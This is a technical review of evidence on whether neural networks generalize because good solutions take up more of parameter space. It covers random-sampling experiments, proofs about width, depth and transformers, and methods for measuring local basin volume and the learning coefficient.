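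Pakman and colleagues typically flipped three to nine weights at a time, and stopped when each visit changed g by less than one part in 100,000. They split the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each window on its own graphics processor, and occasionally swapped networks between neighboring walks. At each step, they tested a network on the full training set and 10,000 test images. In the 645-hour run, each walk made nearly 970 million steps.

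To save time, they estimated g only for networks that misclassified at most five training images, and only within a ten-point band of test accuracy around the peak. For random sampling, they report the test accuracy at the peak for networks with no training errors. The density falls so steeply on either side that a random solution would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that peak.

### What happened with 30, 300 and 600 images

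Pakman and colleagues tried three networks. The base model has one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. The deeper model adds a second convolutional layer and has 76,282 weights. The wider model doubles the number of hidden units and has 151,862 weights.

Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, which isn't possible with binary weights, so the team used BinaryConnect for the trained networks. This method keeps a continuous version of each weight for training and uses a binary version to compute the network's output. The team used Adam for the updates, computing each one from either the whole training set (full batch) or a batch of 5, 30 or 60 images.

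Each cell gives values for 30, 300 and 600 training images, in that order. The accuracies and gaps come from Pakman and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Data and model | Random accuracy (%) | Full-batch accuracy (%) | Small-batch accuracy (%) | Gap, full-batch minus random (points) | Random error ÷ full-batch error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 66.6 / 75.0 | 58.7 / 83.2 / 88.5 | 55.9 / 78.3 / 81.7 | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 | 1.7 / 2.0 / 2.2 |
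| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 70.5 / 72.9 | 55.2 / 78.8 / 85.5 | 46.2 / 77.0 / 80.0 | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 | 1.6 / 1.4 / 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 68.7 / 77.1 | 59.5 / 84.1 / 89.0 | 58.0 / 83.6 / 87.3 | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 | 1.7 / 2.0 / 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 62.1 / 67.3 | 58.8 / 76.5 / 76.4 | 56.3 / 69.4 / 75.7 | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 | 1.7 / 1.6 / 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 61.5 / 65.6 | 53.6 / 72.8 / 71.0 | 49.9 / 67.6 / 72.4 | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 | 1.5 / 1.4 / 1.2 |
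| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 62.0 / 68.1 | 61.2 / 77.5 / 79.6 | 59.0 / 76.9 / 79.8 | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 | 1.7 / 1.7 / 1.6 |

Trained networks generalize better than random ones in every case, so claim (b) in its plain form fails at all three sizes. Random solutions still do better than guessing, which gives 10 percent accuracy with ten classes. With 30 MNIST images, random solutions of the base model achieve 38 percent of the improvement over guessing that full-batch training does, and with 600 images they achieve 83 percent. By this measure, the architecture and the data account for most of the improvement at 600 images, without help from an optimizer.

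Full-batch training did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the noise in small batches isn't what gives training its advantage. But both kinds of training used Adam, so the table doesn't show how plain gradient descent would compare with random sampling.

### How firm the trend is

Pakman and colleagues conclude that optimization matters most when data are scarce, and that typical random solutions approach trained ones as data accumulate. The abstract on the conference website says that the advantage of SGD diminishes as the training set grows, while the paper says that it "generally" does. The qualification is needed because, although the gap narrows between 30 and 300 images in all twelve comparisons (six rows, two ways of training), it widens between 300 and 600 images in four of them. For the deeper model on MNIST, the gap to full-batch training falls from 25.7 points to 8.3, then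 rises to 12.6.

The direction of the trend also depends on the measure. In the base model on MNIST, the accuracy gap in percentage points falls by more than half, but random solutions go from making 1.7 times as many errors as trained networks to 2.2 times as many. Both methods improve, but training reduces errors proportionally faster. On Fashion-MNIST, the error ratio falls along with the gap. The gap has to shrink as both methods approach perfect accuracy, so it tends to make convergence look stronger than it is.

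Random sampling also needs more data than training to generalize equally well. On a straight line between the full-batch results for 30 and 300 MNIST images, with the number of images on a logarithmic scale, random sampling of the base model with 300 images matches training with about 63, and random sampling with 600 matches training with about 139. Random sampling needs nearly five times the data in the first case and a little over four times in the second. The same calculation for the base model on Fashion-MNIST gives about 6.5 times at both sizes. These figures are rough, but they show little sign that the gap narrows as the number of images grows.

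The gap on Fashion-MNIST narrowed partly because the trained networks did not improve. When the training set doubled from 300 to 600 images, the full-batch accuracy of the base model fell from 76.5 to 76.4 percent, and that of the deeper model fell from 72.8 to 71.0 percent. More data should help, so BinaryConnect may have trained these networks badly. The standard deviations at 600 images, about four and five points, also suggest erratic training. A better training method for binary networks might restore some of the gap.

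The density curves become narrower as the training set grows, which means the test accuracies of random solutions become more similar. Pakman and colleagues interpret this as a growing influence of the architecture. But a narrow peak supports the volume hypothesis only if it lies near the accuracy that training reaches. For the base model with 600 MNIST images, the peak is at 75.0 percent, while full-batch training reaches 88.5 percent, which is outside the ten-point band in which they measured the density. The experiment therefore doesn't show how small a share of the networks that fit the training images do as well as the trained ones. Each added image also removes some networks from the set that fits, but as Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, the hypothesis makes no prediction about absolute volumes.

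The studies also disagree on how network size affects random solutions. Pakman and colleagues found that these solutions usually generalize better in wider networks, Peleg and Hein found that width has almost no effect, and Zhang found that it makes them worse. Depth helped in Zhang's experiments, hurt in Peleg and Hein's, and had mixed effects in those of Pakman and colleagues, who attribute the discrepancies to the particular networks and datasets. That explanation may be right, but the results still show no consistent trend with network size that could be extrapolated to a language model.

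Binary weights limit the comparison with ordinary networks too. Peleg and Hein's most telling result came from changing the scale of the starting weights, which is impossible when every weight is +1 or −1. Binary networks also have no continuous valleys for an optimizer to move through once they fit the data. Nobody has shown that continuous networks follow the same trend between 30 and 600 images.

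One earlier result goes beyond 600 images. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 MNIST images and found posterior sampling slightly more accurate than training, so the gap had closed. This supports the trend, with two reservations. First, their Gaussian process had to match the labels as numbers, which is a stricter test than getting each label right and rules out many of the narrow fits that Guess and Check accepts. Second, they stopped training at the first perfect fit, so their networks did not get the further training that helped SGD so much in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

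### From hundreds of images to trillions of tokens

The largest training set that Pakman and colleagues used, 600 images, is 20 times the size of the smallest. A training set of ten trillion tokens is about 17 billion times larger again. Many different curves would pass close to their three data points and give completely different predictions at that size.

If the gap did keep shrinking, random and trained models would, with enough data, score almost equally on new text from the same sources as the training data. Even then, the random model could make twice as many avoidable errors. That difference would matter in practice, because a small improvement in a language model's average loss can take a great deal of computation.

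Agreement at that scale might also be weak evidence about volume. A model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, for example, would have 1,000 tokens for each parameter. With that much data for its size, it would have little room to do well on the training text and badly on similar new text. Two such models with the same training loss would have nearly the same test loss, whether an optimizer or a random draw had found them. Claim (b) would then hold for ordinary statistical reasons, even if the shape of the parameter space played no part in producing good solutions. The volume hypothesis is most informative when many different solutions fit the data, and random sampling has done worst under those conditions.

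Even a very large dataset can contain little data on some situations. A model may train on trillions of tokens of which only a few hundred bear on some unusual situation, so its effective training set for that situation is small. By analogy with the image experiments, the optimizer could then have a large influence on the model's behavior there, even if random and trained models had the same average loss. None of these studies tested this, because their test data came from the same source as their training data. The game-playing agent that learned to run to the right-hand edge shows why the range of situations in the data matters as well as the amount. More episodes of the same kind would not have helped, because the coin was at the edge in all of them.

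## What proofs say about width, depth and transformers

The sampling experiments use at most a few hundred images. A proof can cover networks of any size, but only if the networks are simple enough to analyze. Some proofs give conditions under which random solutions generalize, and one gives a case where they don't. Two papers from 2026 estimate how much of a transformer's parameter space solves a given task.

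### Why Guess and Check can generalize

Guess and Check looks at nothing except whether a network fits the training data. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, explain why it can still generalize. Suppose that some target rule gives every image its correct label, and that a random draw of the weights computes this rule with probability p. Then:

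1. Take a network that mislabels more than a fraction ε of new images. The chance that it labels N independent training images correctly is less than (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN).
2. Fix a list of M networks before looking at the data. The chance that any bad network on the list fits all N images is at most M × e^(−εN). This is no more than δ once N reaches [ln M + ln(1/δ)] / ε.
3. Guess and Check works through such a list, because it draws networks without using the data. It stops no later than when it draws the target, which fits any training set. That takes about 1/p draws on average, so M is about 1/p, and N needs to be of order ln(1/p) / ε.

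The number of draws varies from run to run. After allowing for this, Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ whenever N is larger than

[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

For example, if p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε and δ are both 5 percent, then ln(1/p) is about 230, the second term is about 11, and 4,830 images are enough. The sampling would take around 10¹⁰⁰ draws, which no computer could finish, but the number of images grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. If p were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, about 46,300 images would be enough.

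A companion result shows that when the target's probability p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and there are 10,000 training images, networks with an error of 5 percent or more almost certainly make up less than 10⁻¹⁹ of the volume that fits the images. So good solutions dominate the volume when the target is probable enough and there are enough data. The volume hypothesis also requires SGD to sample in proportion to volume, which the proof doesn't show.

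Pakman and colleagues also credit this argument to their co-author Berchenko, who studied an equivalent "naive algorithm" in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024). Berchenko holds that simplicity bias comes from the difference between building a function out of random choices and picking one uniformly at random, and that it doesn't depend on the optimizer.

The bias toward simple functions comes from spare parameters that don't affect the output. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with computer programs written as strings of a fixed length, where the computer ignores everything after the first END marker. If a program needs only 20 bits, including the marker, any bits can follow it, so it takes up at least 2⁻²⁰ of all the strings, however long they are. If every string had to stop at its marker, each program would appear only once, and short programs would lose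 their advantage.

### The narrow teacher

To put a number on p, Buzaglo and colleagues assume a "narrow teacher". This is a network that labels everything correctly and has the same depth as the sampled network, the "student", but far fewer units per layer. They also assume that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The student copies the teacher if some of its units have the teacher's weights and all its other units have outgoing weights of zero. With one hidden layer and no bias terms,

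p ≥ Q^−(d × t + s),

where d is the number of inputs, t the number of hidden units in the teacher and s the number in the student.

With 100 inputs, 5 teacher units, 1,000 student units and 4 possible values per weight, the exponent is 1,500. At the same 5 percent levels as before, about 41,800 images are enough. A bound that counted all 101,000 student weights would require about 2.8 million. An extra hidden unit adds 101 weights but raises the exponent by only 1, because only one of those weights has to be zero. In networks with more layers, an extra unit raises the exponent by more, unless each unit has a scaling parameter that can switch it off.

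Nobody knows whether such narrow teachers exist for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small one would have to be for their bound to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the large ImageNet dataset. It would have about 5 percent of ResNet-50's channels in each layer and about 159,000 parameters. They note that ordinary training might not find such a network even if it exists.

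The theorem is compatible with the poor results Peleg and Hein got from random sampling. It guarantees a low error above a certain number of images, and their 16 to 32 images are far too few for that guarantee to apply.

### A case where width defeats random sampling

The guarantee weakens as the student gets wider, but that alone doesn't show that random sampling fails. Alexander and colleagues proved that it can fail, using a simplified model called matrix factorization. The network is a product of matrices,

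W = W_d σ(W_(d−1) … σ(W₁)),

where d is the depth, σ is an activation function applied to every entry, and the width is the size of the inner matrices. The task is to recover a hidden matrix of low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The training data are weighted sums of the hidden matrix's entries, with fewer sums than entries. The test loss covers only directions that the training sums leave undetermined, so a network has to fill in missing information to do well.

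The theorem on width applies to activations with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh or no activation. As width grows, Guess and Check becomes no more likely to generalize than a single random draw that ignores the data. With normally distributed weights, the difference in probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. This is because each entry of W is a sum of many random contributions. In a wide enough network the entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, so the training sums contain no information about the undetermined directions.

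An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent does generalize here for networks with two layers and no activation. But it requires the variance of the starting weights to shrink at least as fast as the width to the power of −13.5, which is a factor of 10⁻²⁷ at a width of 100. The theorem on random sampling keeps the scale of the weights fixed, apart from the usual adjustment for width. The two theorems therefore assume different starting distributions as width grows, and some of gradient descent's advantage may come from the tiny starting weights.

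Alexander and colleagues also ran experiments on five-by-five, rank-one matrices, using 15 training sums. Guess and Check fell to chance as width increased. Gradient descent did well at every width with no activation or with tanh, and somewhat less well with a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

Depth had the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied together, one direction comes to dominate, and the product approaches a matrix of rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one and the network has no activation function, the chance that a random solution generalizes badly falls at least as fast as 1/depth. For this result, Alexander and colleagues rescaled each random draw so that the product had a fixed size. The theorem depends on this bias toward rank one matching the target, so the same bias would presumably hurt generalization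 if the hidden matrix had rank three.

The width result agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that the gap between random and trained networks grows with width. It suggests that random sampling may work poorly for language models, which usually have thousands of units per layer and at most a hundred or so layers. However, the theorems contain unknown constants, so nobody can use them to calculate how much width is too much for a given depth.

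The inputs also differ. In matrix factorization, each column of W is the network's output for a separate input, and the inputs have no features in common. Images share many features with other images, as sentences do with other sentences, so a very wide random network gives related outputs for related inputs. The matrix K described these relationships in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues. Posterior sampling from infinitely wide networks generalized well there given 10,000 images of digits, so width alone does not make random solutions fail on realistic data.

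### Transformers on very long strings

At each position in a sequence, a transformer's attention mechanism scores all the positions it can read, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the signals using those weights. Theorists often test it on strings of 0s and 1s with simple tasks:

- FIRST: give the first bit.
- MAJORITY: decide whether more than half the bits are 1.
- INDEX: give the bit at position k, where a token at the end of the string specifies k.
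- PARITY: decide whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) is the more pessimistic of the two papers. They studied transformers with residual connections, layer normalization and any fixed number of layers. They required the output to stay a fixed margin away from the boundary between the two answers, however long the string.

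With bounded weights, attention in these models spreads over all n positions, so changing one bit usually has an effect of about 1/n. Layer normalization can magnify the effect because it divides a signal by its spread, which may be tiny. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the magnification. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant, every transformer fails on long enough strings unless the correct answer is always the same.

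Without the constant, the magnification has no limit, but only a tiny part of parameter space uses it. Almost every transformer therefore has many long strings where changing any single bit leaves the answer the same. FIRST and PARITY have no such strings, because changing the first bit always changes the answer to both. So the weights that solve either task at every length have zero volume. MAJORITY has exponentially many such strings, so the proof doesn't rule out a positive volume for it, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that it has one.

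Training can still succeed at practical lengths when a function has zero volume. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers that reliably learned FIRST, but not PARITY, at moderate lengths. Their theorem covers all lengths at once and doesn't estimate the length at which failures begin. They correctly argue that a function with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, but real training strings have limited length, and weights that handle FIRST up to that length can still have positive volume.

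### How fast the volume shrinks with length

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, follow Kövér and colleagues but measure the volume separately at each string length. (This is David Chiang, not the Chiang of the Guess and Check experiments.) They draw every weight uniformly from a fixed range, and the volume at length n is the share of draws that give a transformer that is correct on every string of length n.

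Their transformers have one layer and one attention head, with no residual connections or layer normalization. They multiply the attention scores by ln n, a technique that some Qwen language models have used. For FIRST and INDEX, the transformers also receive each position j as the numbers j and j². Attention can then stay focused on one position as the string grows, which is why FIRST keeps a constant share of the volume here.

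Zhu and Chiang trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each task except PARITY, using strings of up to 51 bits. The accuracies below are averages on strings of 511 bits, about ten times the longest training length. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

| Task | Share of weights that solve length n | Accuracy at 511 bits |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Constant | 100.0% |
| MAJORITY | Of order 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
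| INDEX | Of order 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| PARITY | Zero for long enough strings | Not trained |

For MAJORITY, the network has no information about positions and must separate strings with (n − 1)/2 ones from strings with (n + 1)/2. The difference between these counts becomes a smaller fraction of the string as n grows, so the boundary needs more precise weights. For PARITY, each additional 1 must reverse the answer, and a fixed number of ReLU units can produce only a limited number of reversals.

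INDEX requires the attention score to peak at position k for every k from 1 to n. When a network is slightly wrong, the peak drifts away from k. Zhu and Chiang trace this drift to two combinations of weights that should both be zero. The effect of an error grows as k² for the first combination and as k for the second. To keep the peak in place up to position n, the first must be within about 1/n² of zero and the second within about 1/n. The share of weights that meets both conditions is of order 1/n² × 1/n = 1/n³, or about one in a million at n = 100, ignoring constant factors.

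The trained networks fit this account. Among 100 INDEX networks with five different maximum training lengths, those with smaller errors in the two combinations tended to be more accurate on longer strings.

These rates matter for the volume hypothesis because they suggest what random sampling would do with the same training data. If the rates already hold at these lengths, the share of random networks that solve the task exactly falls between 51 and 511 bits by a factor of about 16 for MAJORITY and about 1,000 for INDEX. Of the random networks that solve INDEX up to 51 bits, perhaps one in a thousand would also solve it at 511, so fitting the training strings would not ensure success on longer ones.

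### A redesign and an exception

Zhu and Chiang used their analysis to redesign the network for INDEX. They passed part of the attention calculation through a function with a bounded output, so that the k² error no longer grows with length. The share of exact solutions then shrinks only as 1/n, and average accuracy at 511 bits rose from about 60 to 85 percent. Both networks had the same number of trainable parameters, the same starting weights and the same training examples, so the redesign almost certainly caused the improvement. It is less clear that the larger volume caused it, because the redesign also changed the gradients that training follows.

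MAJORITY is a counterexample. When Zhu and Chiang added sine and cosine position codes, the share of exact solutions fell faster, as 1/(n³ log n), but accuracy at 511 bits rose from 82.6 to 87.5 percent. That share also falls faster than the share for INDEX, yet the networks were about 28 points more accurate on MAJORITY.

Part of the explanation may be that an exact solution has to answer every string correctly, while accuracy is an average over strings. If each bit is a fair coin flip, a MAJORITY network that misplaces its boundary by one count gets only about 3.5 percent of 511-bit strings wrong. In INDEX, a drifting peak can make the network read the wrong bit for many values of k. The volume of exact solutions can therefore be small even when the volume of nearly correct ones is large.

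### What the proofs leave out

The table compares the settings of the main theorems.

| Theorems | Residual connections | Layer normalization | Number of layers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzaglo and colleagues | No | No | Any, if the weights take discrete values | Anything a narrow teacher labels correctly |
| Alexander and colleagues | No | No | Two or more | Sums of a hidden matrix's entries |
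| Kövér and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Any fixed number | Strings of bits |
| Zhu and Chiang | No | No | One | Strings of bits |

The missing parts could change the results in either direction. Residual connections might make simple functions more common, because a surplus layer that outputs zero would leave the signal unchanged. Layer normalization makes the teacher argument harder to apply. Buzaglo and colleagues expect similar results for attention layers only if the student has redundant attention heads and no layer normalization. Zhu and Chiang warn that adding residual connections or layer normalization could change the size and shape of the set of exact solutions. Depth also matters because two-layer transformers can solve some problems with far fewer units than one-layer transformers need.

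A more basic difficulty is that no network can predict every next word in natural text. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their theorem to teachers that make errors, but the number of examples needed then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The theorem also requires a narrow teacher for language. Larger language models have generally predicted text better than smaller ones trained in the same way, which suggests that a very small teacher would make many avoidable errors.

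By a rough calculation, the argument is far from giving a useful guarantee. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for a 31-million-parameter language model, one in 10 to the power of 360 million, is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one. If p were that small, the argument would do no better than a bound that counts the stored bits, and at ε = 5 percent it would require about 17 billion independent examples. But p could be much larger, because their estimate leaves out any other regions that compute the same function.

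## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Drawing random weights will never produce a language model in practice, but Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability by starting from a trained model and measuring how far its weights could move before its behavior changed. This gives the network's local volume, which is the prior probability of the region within that limit. The method needs only a trained network and many test runs, so it works on models far too large for Guess and Check.

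### Random directions and a loss cutoff

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used the basic method on small classifiers. They defined a basin as the set of points near a trained network where the training loss is below 0.1, and estimated its volume as follows:

1. Pick a random direction in weight space.
2. Move the weights in that direction until the loss reaches 0.1, and record the distance r.
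3. Raise r to the power n, the number of parameters.
4. Repeat for 3,000 directions, average the results, and multiply by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

The power n appears because volume in n dimensions grows as the nth power of distance. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 2², and doubling the radius of an n-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 2ⁿ. The method counts only points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the basin, so it misses any part of the basin that only a bent path can reach.

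Huang and colleagues also needed networks that fit the training data but generalize badly, which ordinary training rarely produces. They made some by "poisoning" the training with added images for which the loss rewarded wrong answers. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both labeled every training image correctly, but the ordinary network got 97.1 percent of the test images right and the poisoned one 28.2 percent. Huang and colleagues estimated that the basins around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around bad ones.

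A small difference in distance can produce that figure. The same type of network had 269,722 parameters in their CIFAR-10 experiment. With that many parameters, a 9 percent larger radius gives a volume about 10^10,000 times larger.

Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation. A poisoned network has to fit the usual training images and give wrong answers on the extra ones. Each extra requirement shrinks the region of weights that satisfies them all, whether or not it harms generalization.

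### Why a typical direction gives the wrong answer

Suppose a basin is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its n axes and 10 along the other half. The product of the radii is 10^(n/2), so the basin's volume is 10^(n/2) times that of a unit ball. A ball with the same volume would have a radius of √10, or about 3.16, which is the geometric mean of the ellipsoid's radii.

When n is large, a random direction has almost exactly half of its squared length along the short axes and half along the long ones. The distance r to the edge then satisfies

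1/r² = ½ × (1/1²) + ½ × (1/10²) = 0.505,

so r is about 1.41. In other words, r² is the harmonic mean of the squared radii, which depends mostly on the shortest axes. Nearly every sample gives about 1.41ⁿ, when the correct answer is 3.16ⁿ. With 1,000 parameters the estimate is too small by a factor of about 10^352, and with a million parameters by about 10^352,000.

The average over all possible directions is still correct because a few directions give enormous values. Nearly all of the ellipsoid's volume lies in directions with about 99 percent of their squared length along the long axes. With 1,000 parameters, the chance of drawing such a direction at random is roughly 1 in 10^350, so taking more samples doesn't help.

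The errors are almost always underestimates. Scherlis and Belrose show that the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m). The estimate is therefore a very safe lower limit, but it can still rank two networks in the wrong order. With a million parameters, the ellipsoid is about 199,000 orders of magnitude larger than a ball of radius 2, yet typical samples would make it look about 153,000 orders of magnitude smaller. Comparing a good network with a bad one is safe only if their basins have similar shapes or the true difference in volume is much larger than the bias.

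### Corrections for language models

Scherlis and Belrose defined the region using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead of loss. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They compared the outputs of the original and altered networks on each input, and usually required the average divergence to stay below 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This suits a language model because the original network's divergence from itself is exactly zero, even though its loss is not. It is also a stricter test, because it excludes an altered network that predicts text equally well but makes different predictions.

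They also replaced ordinary volume, which can be infinite, with probability under the prior, a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In one set of handwritten digits, for example, several pixels are never used in the validation images, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the result. Under the Gaussian prior, any region's probability is at most one.

Their third change deals with the bias toward short axes. They multiply each random direction *u* by a matrix P that stretches it along the weights that matter least, and then average

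(r / |P*u*|)ⁿ,

where r is the distance to the edge in the stretched direction and P has determinant 1. (With the Gaussian prior, an integral along the line replaces rⁿ.) Dividing by |P*u*| keeps the average correct. For the ellipsoid above, a P that stretches the long axes ten times as much as the short ones would make every sample exactly right.

For a real network, the researchers have to estimate which weights matter least. Adam's second-moment buffer already stores a running average of each weight's squared gradients, and a weight with small past gradients can probably move a long way without much effect. Because large overestimates are so unlikely, the researchers could also compare choices of P by which gave the largest volume.

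### A small classifier, a poisoned one and a language model

Scherlis and Belrose first tried several choices of P on a 4,810-weight network trained on handwritten digits. Adam's second-moment buffers worked about as well as the curvature of the loss for each weight separately, and both gave much larger volumes than unstretched directions. The full curvature matrix, which also includes interactions between weights, hardly helped. This surprised them, because the full matrix would be the ideal choice if the region were a perfect ellipsoid. They suggest that the flattest directions near the network may not line up with the longest directions of the whole region. Even with 3,000 samples, the estimate was almost equal to the largest single sample, so one direction largely determined the result.

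They then trained ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with and without poisoning. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without the correction. This held on test images and also on clean training images, where the two networks behaved almost identically. A researcher could therefore detect the poor generalization without knowing which images were used as poison.

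For much of the run, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only at around 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose think that the poison at first slowed learning and later forced the network to memorize. Local volume thus reflects how much a network has learned as well as how well it generalizes, so comparing networks at different stages of learning can mislead.

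The language model was Pythia 31M, an open model with checkpoints saved throughout training. Scherlis and Belrose measured its behavior on 20 passages containing 10,926 tokens. Its local volume dropped quickly early in training and then declined smoothly. They had predicted a decline, since a model that has learned more should take more information to specify. The decline doesn't conflict with the volume hypothesis, which compares networks that fit the training data equally well. But the Pythia results don't test the hypothesis either, because they don't include a second language model with the same training loss and worse generalization. Scherlis and Belrose's evidence that good solutions have larger local volumes comes from images.

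### What 39 bits per weight means

The estimate for the trained Pythia model, one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), corresponds to about 1.2 × 10⁹ bits (the exponent times log₂ 10), or the roughly 39 bits per weight given earlier. A file with 32 bits per weight reproduces the model exactly, so an efficient description of a model that only has to behave almost the same should need far fewer than 39.

The downward bias is one possible reason. Each factor of two by which the method underestimates the effective radius adds one bit per weight. The bias was about 1.2 bits per weight in the ellipsoid example, where the radii were 1 and 10, and would be about 4.5 bits with radii of 1 and 1,000. The correction from Adam's buffers raised the Pythia estimate only modestly, so a large bias may remain. To account for 20 of the 39 bits, though, the method would have to underestimate the effective radius by a factor of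 about a million.

The other possible reason is that the trained weights lie far out in the tail of the prior. Under a Gaussian distribution, a weight k standard deviations from zero adds about 0.72k² bits. If the weights' root-mean-square distance from zero were five standard deviations, this would add 18 bits per weight, however wide the region was. Networks usually start with small weights, many of which can grow a great deal over a long training run.

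If the tail accounts for much of the total, the figure reflects the size of the weights more than the complexity of the model's behavior. The same behavior might then have far more prior probability elsewhere in weight space. Pythia uses layer normalization, so shrinking whole groups of weights together can leave the outputs almost unchanged. The shrunken model would lie closer to the center of the prior, but random directions from the trained model would almost never lead to it.

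The tolerance matters less. The measured volume grew roughly as the tolerance to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights, so a tolerance ten times looser would remove about 1.7 bits per weight.

### Basins shrink as the data grow

A poisoned network is an unnatural comparison because nobody would train one by accident. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko instead compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labeled data. For example, they trained one group on 60 MNIST images and another on all 60,000. Both groups fit the 60 images, but test accuracy was 67.5 percent for the first group and 97.7 percent for the second.

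The basins around the worse networks were much larger when measured by the loss on those 60 images. So when data are scarce, solutions that generalize very well exist but occupy small regions, and training finds larger regions whose solutions generalize worse. This supports the idea that training favors larger basins, but goes against the idea that networks in larger basins generalize better, at least with 60 images. Pakman and colleagues similarly found that random solutions had poor accuracy with 30 images.

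In this experiment, fitting more data shrank the basins even when the labels were correct, but poisoned data shrank them considerably more than the same amount of correct data. Having to fit extra data therefore doesn't explain the whole effect of poisoning.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko then measured each network on the same data it had been trained on. On image tasks, the largest distance they found to the edge of a basin followed a power law,

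r_max ∝ D^α,

where D is the number of training images and α is negative. The law held over a thousandfold range of dataset sizes. The exponents and accuracies below are theirs, and the last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Task and network | α | Test accuracy with 0.1% / 100% of the data | Shrinkage of r_max when data grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.085 | 70.5% / 99.1% | 1.8 times |
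| MNIST, fully connected | −0.184 | 67.5% / 97.7% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.234 | 23.0% / 75.5% | 5.0 times |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.339 | 19.7% / 52.8% | 10 times |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.375 | 63.9% / 88.2% | 13 times |

The modest changes in distance correspond to very large changes in volume. The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 parameters, so shrinking the radius by a factor of 3.6 reduces the volume by about 130,000 orders of magnitude.

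The exponents also depend heavily on the details of the measurement, not only on the task, though the power law itself may be a real regularity. For that MNIST network, lowering the loss cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 changed α from −0.18 to −0.26. The researchers normally scaled each random change to the size of the weights in its layer, and without this scaling α was −0.09.

The pattern did not hold for two other tasks, one using points arranged in spirals and the other modular arithmetic. Neither showed any sign of a power law, and training sometimes found smaller basins than those of networks trained on more data. When the researchers trained the arithmetic networks for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500, test accuracy rose dramatically while the training loss hardly changed and the basins steadily shrank. The solutions that generalized had less local volume than the ones that had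 memorized the examples, the reverse of the poisoning result. Fan, Sandlund and Ko point out that many small basins could still have more total volume than a few large ones. They may be right, but they could not check this because they measured basins one at a time.

According to the paper, it is unknown whether language modeling shows a similar structure. The method would need changes to test this, because it relies on finding the region where the loss is below a fixed, small value, and a good language model's loss is never that small.

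### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, studies models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Instead of the volume at one tolerance, it looks at how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance does. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a trained network where the loss is within ε of its value at the center. For small ε,

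V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c and m are constants and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). If λ is 100, for example, making ε ten times smaller shrinks the volume by a factor of about 10^100.

In simple cases, λ is a sum of contributions from independent directions in weight space. A direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance contributes 1/2, one in which it rises with the fourth power contributes 1/4, and one that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change this loss, so the low-loss region is a strip, and λ is 1/2 even though there are two parameters. In a network with d parameters, λ is at most d/2, and a smaller value means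 the weights can vary more while the loss stays low.

The LLC matters for the volume hypothesis because of its role in the Bayesian posterior. With N training examples, a region with average loss L has a posterior probability roughly proportional to

exp(−N × L − λ × ln N).

The loss term grows with N, while the volume term grows only with log N. Suppose one region of a language model's weight space has an LLC a million lower than another's, and the data are ten trillion tokens, treated as independent examples. The lower LLC then gives the first region an advantage of about 30 million nats, which would be canceled if the second region's loss were just 0.000003 nats per token lower. Even an LLC difference of a billion is equivalent to only 0.003 nats per token. If the formula applies at this scale, volume would affect posterior sampling mainly between models with almost identical average loss,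 such as models that differ only in rare situations.

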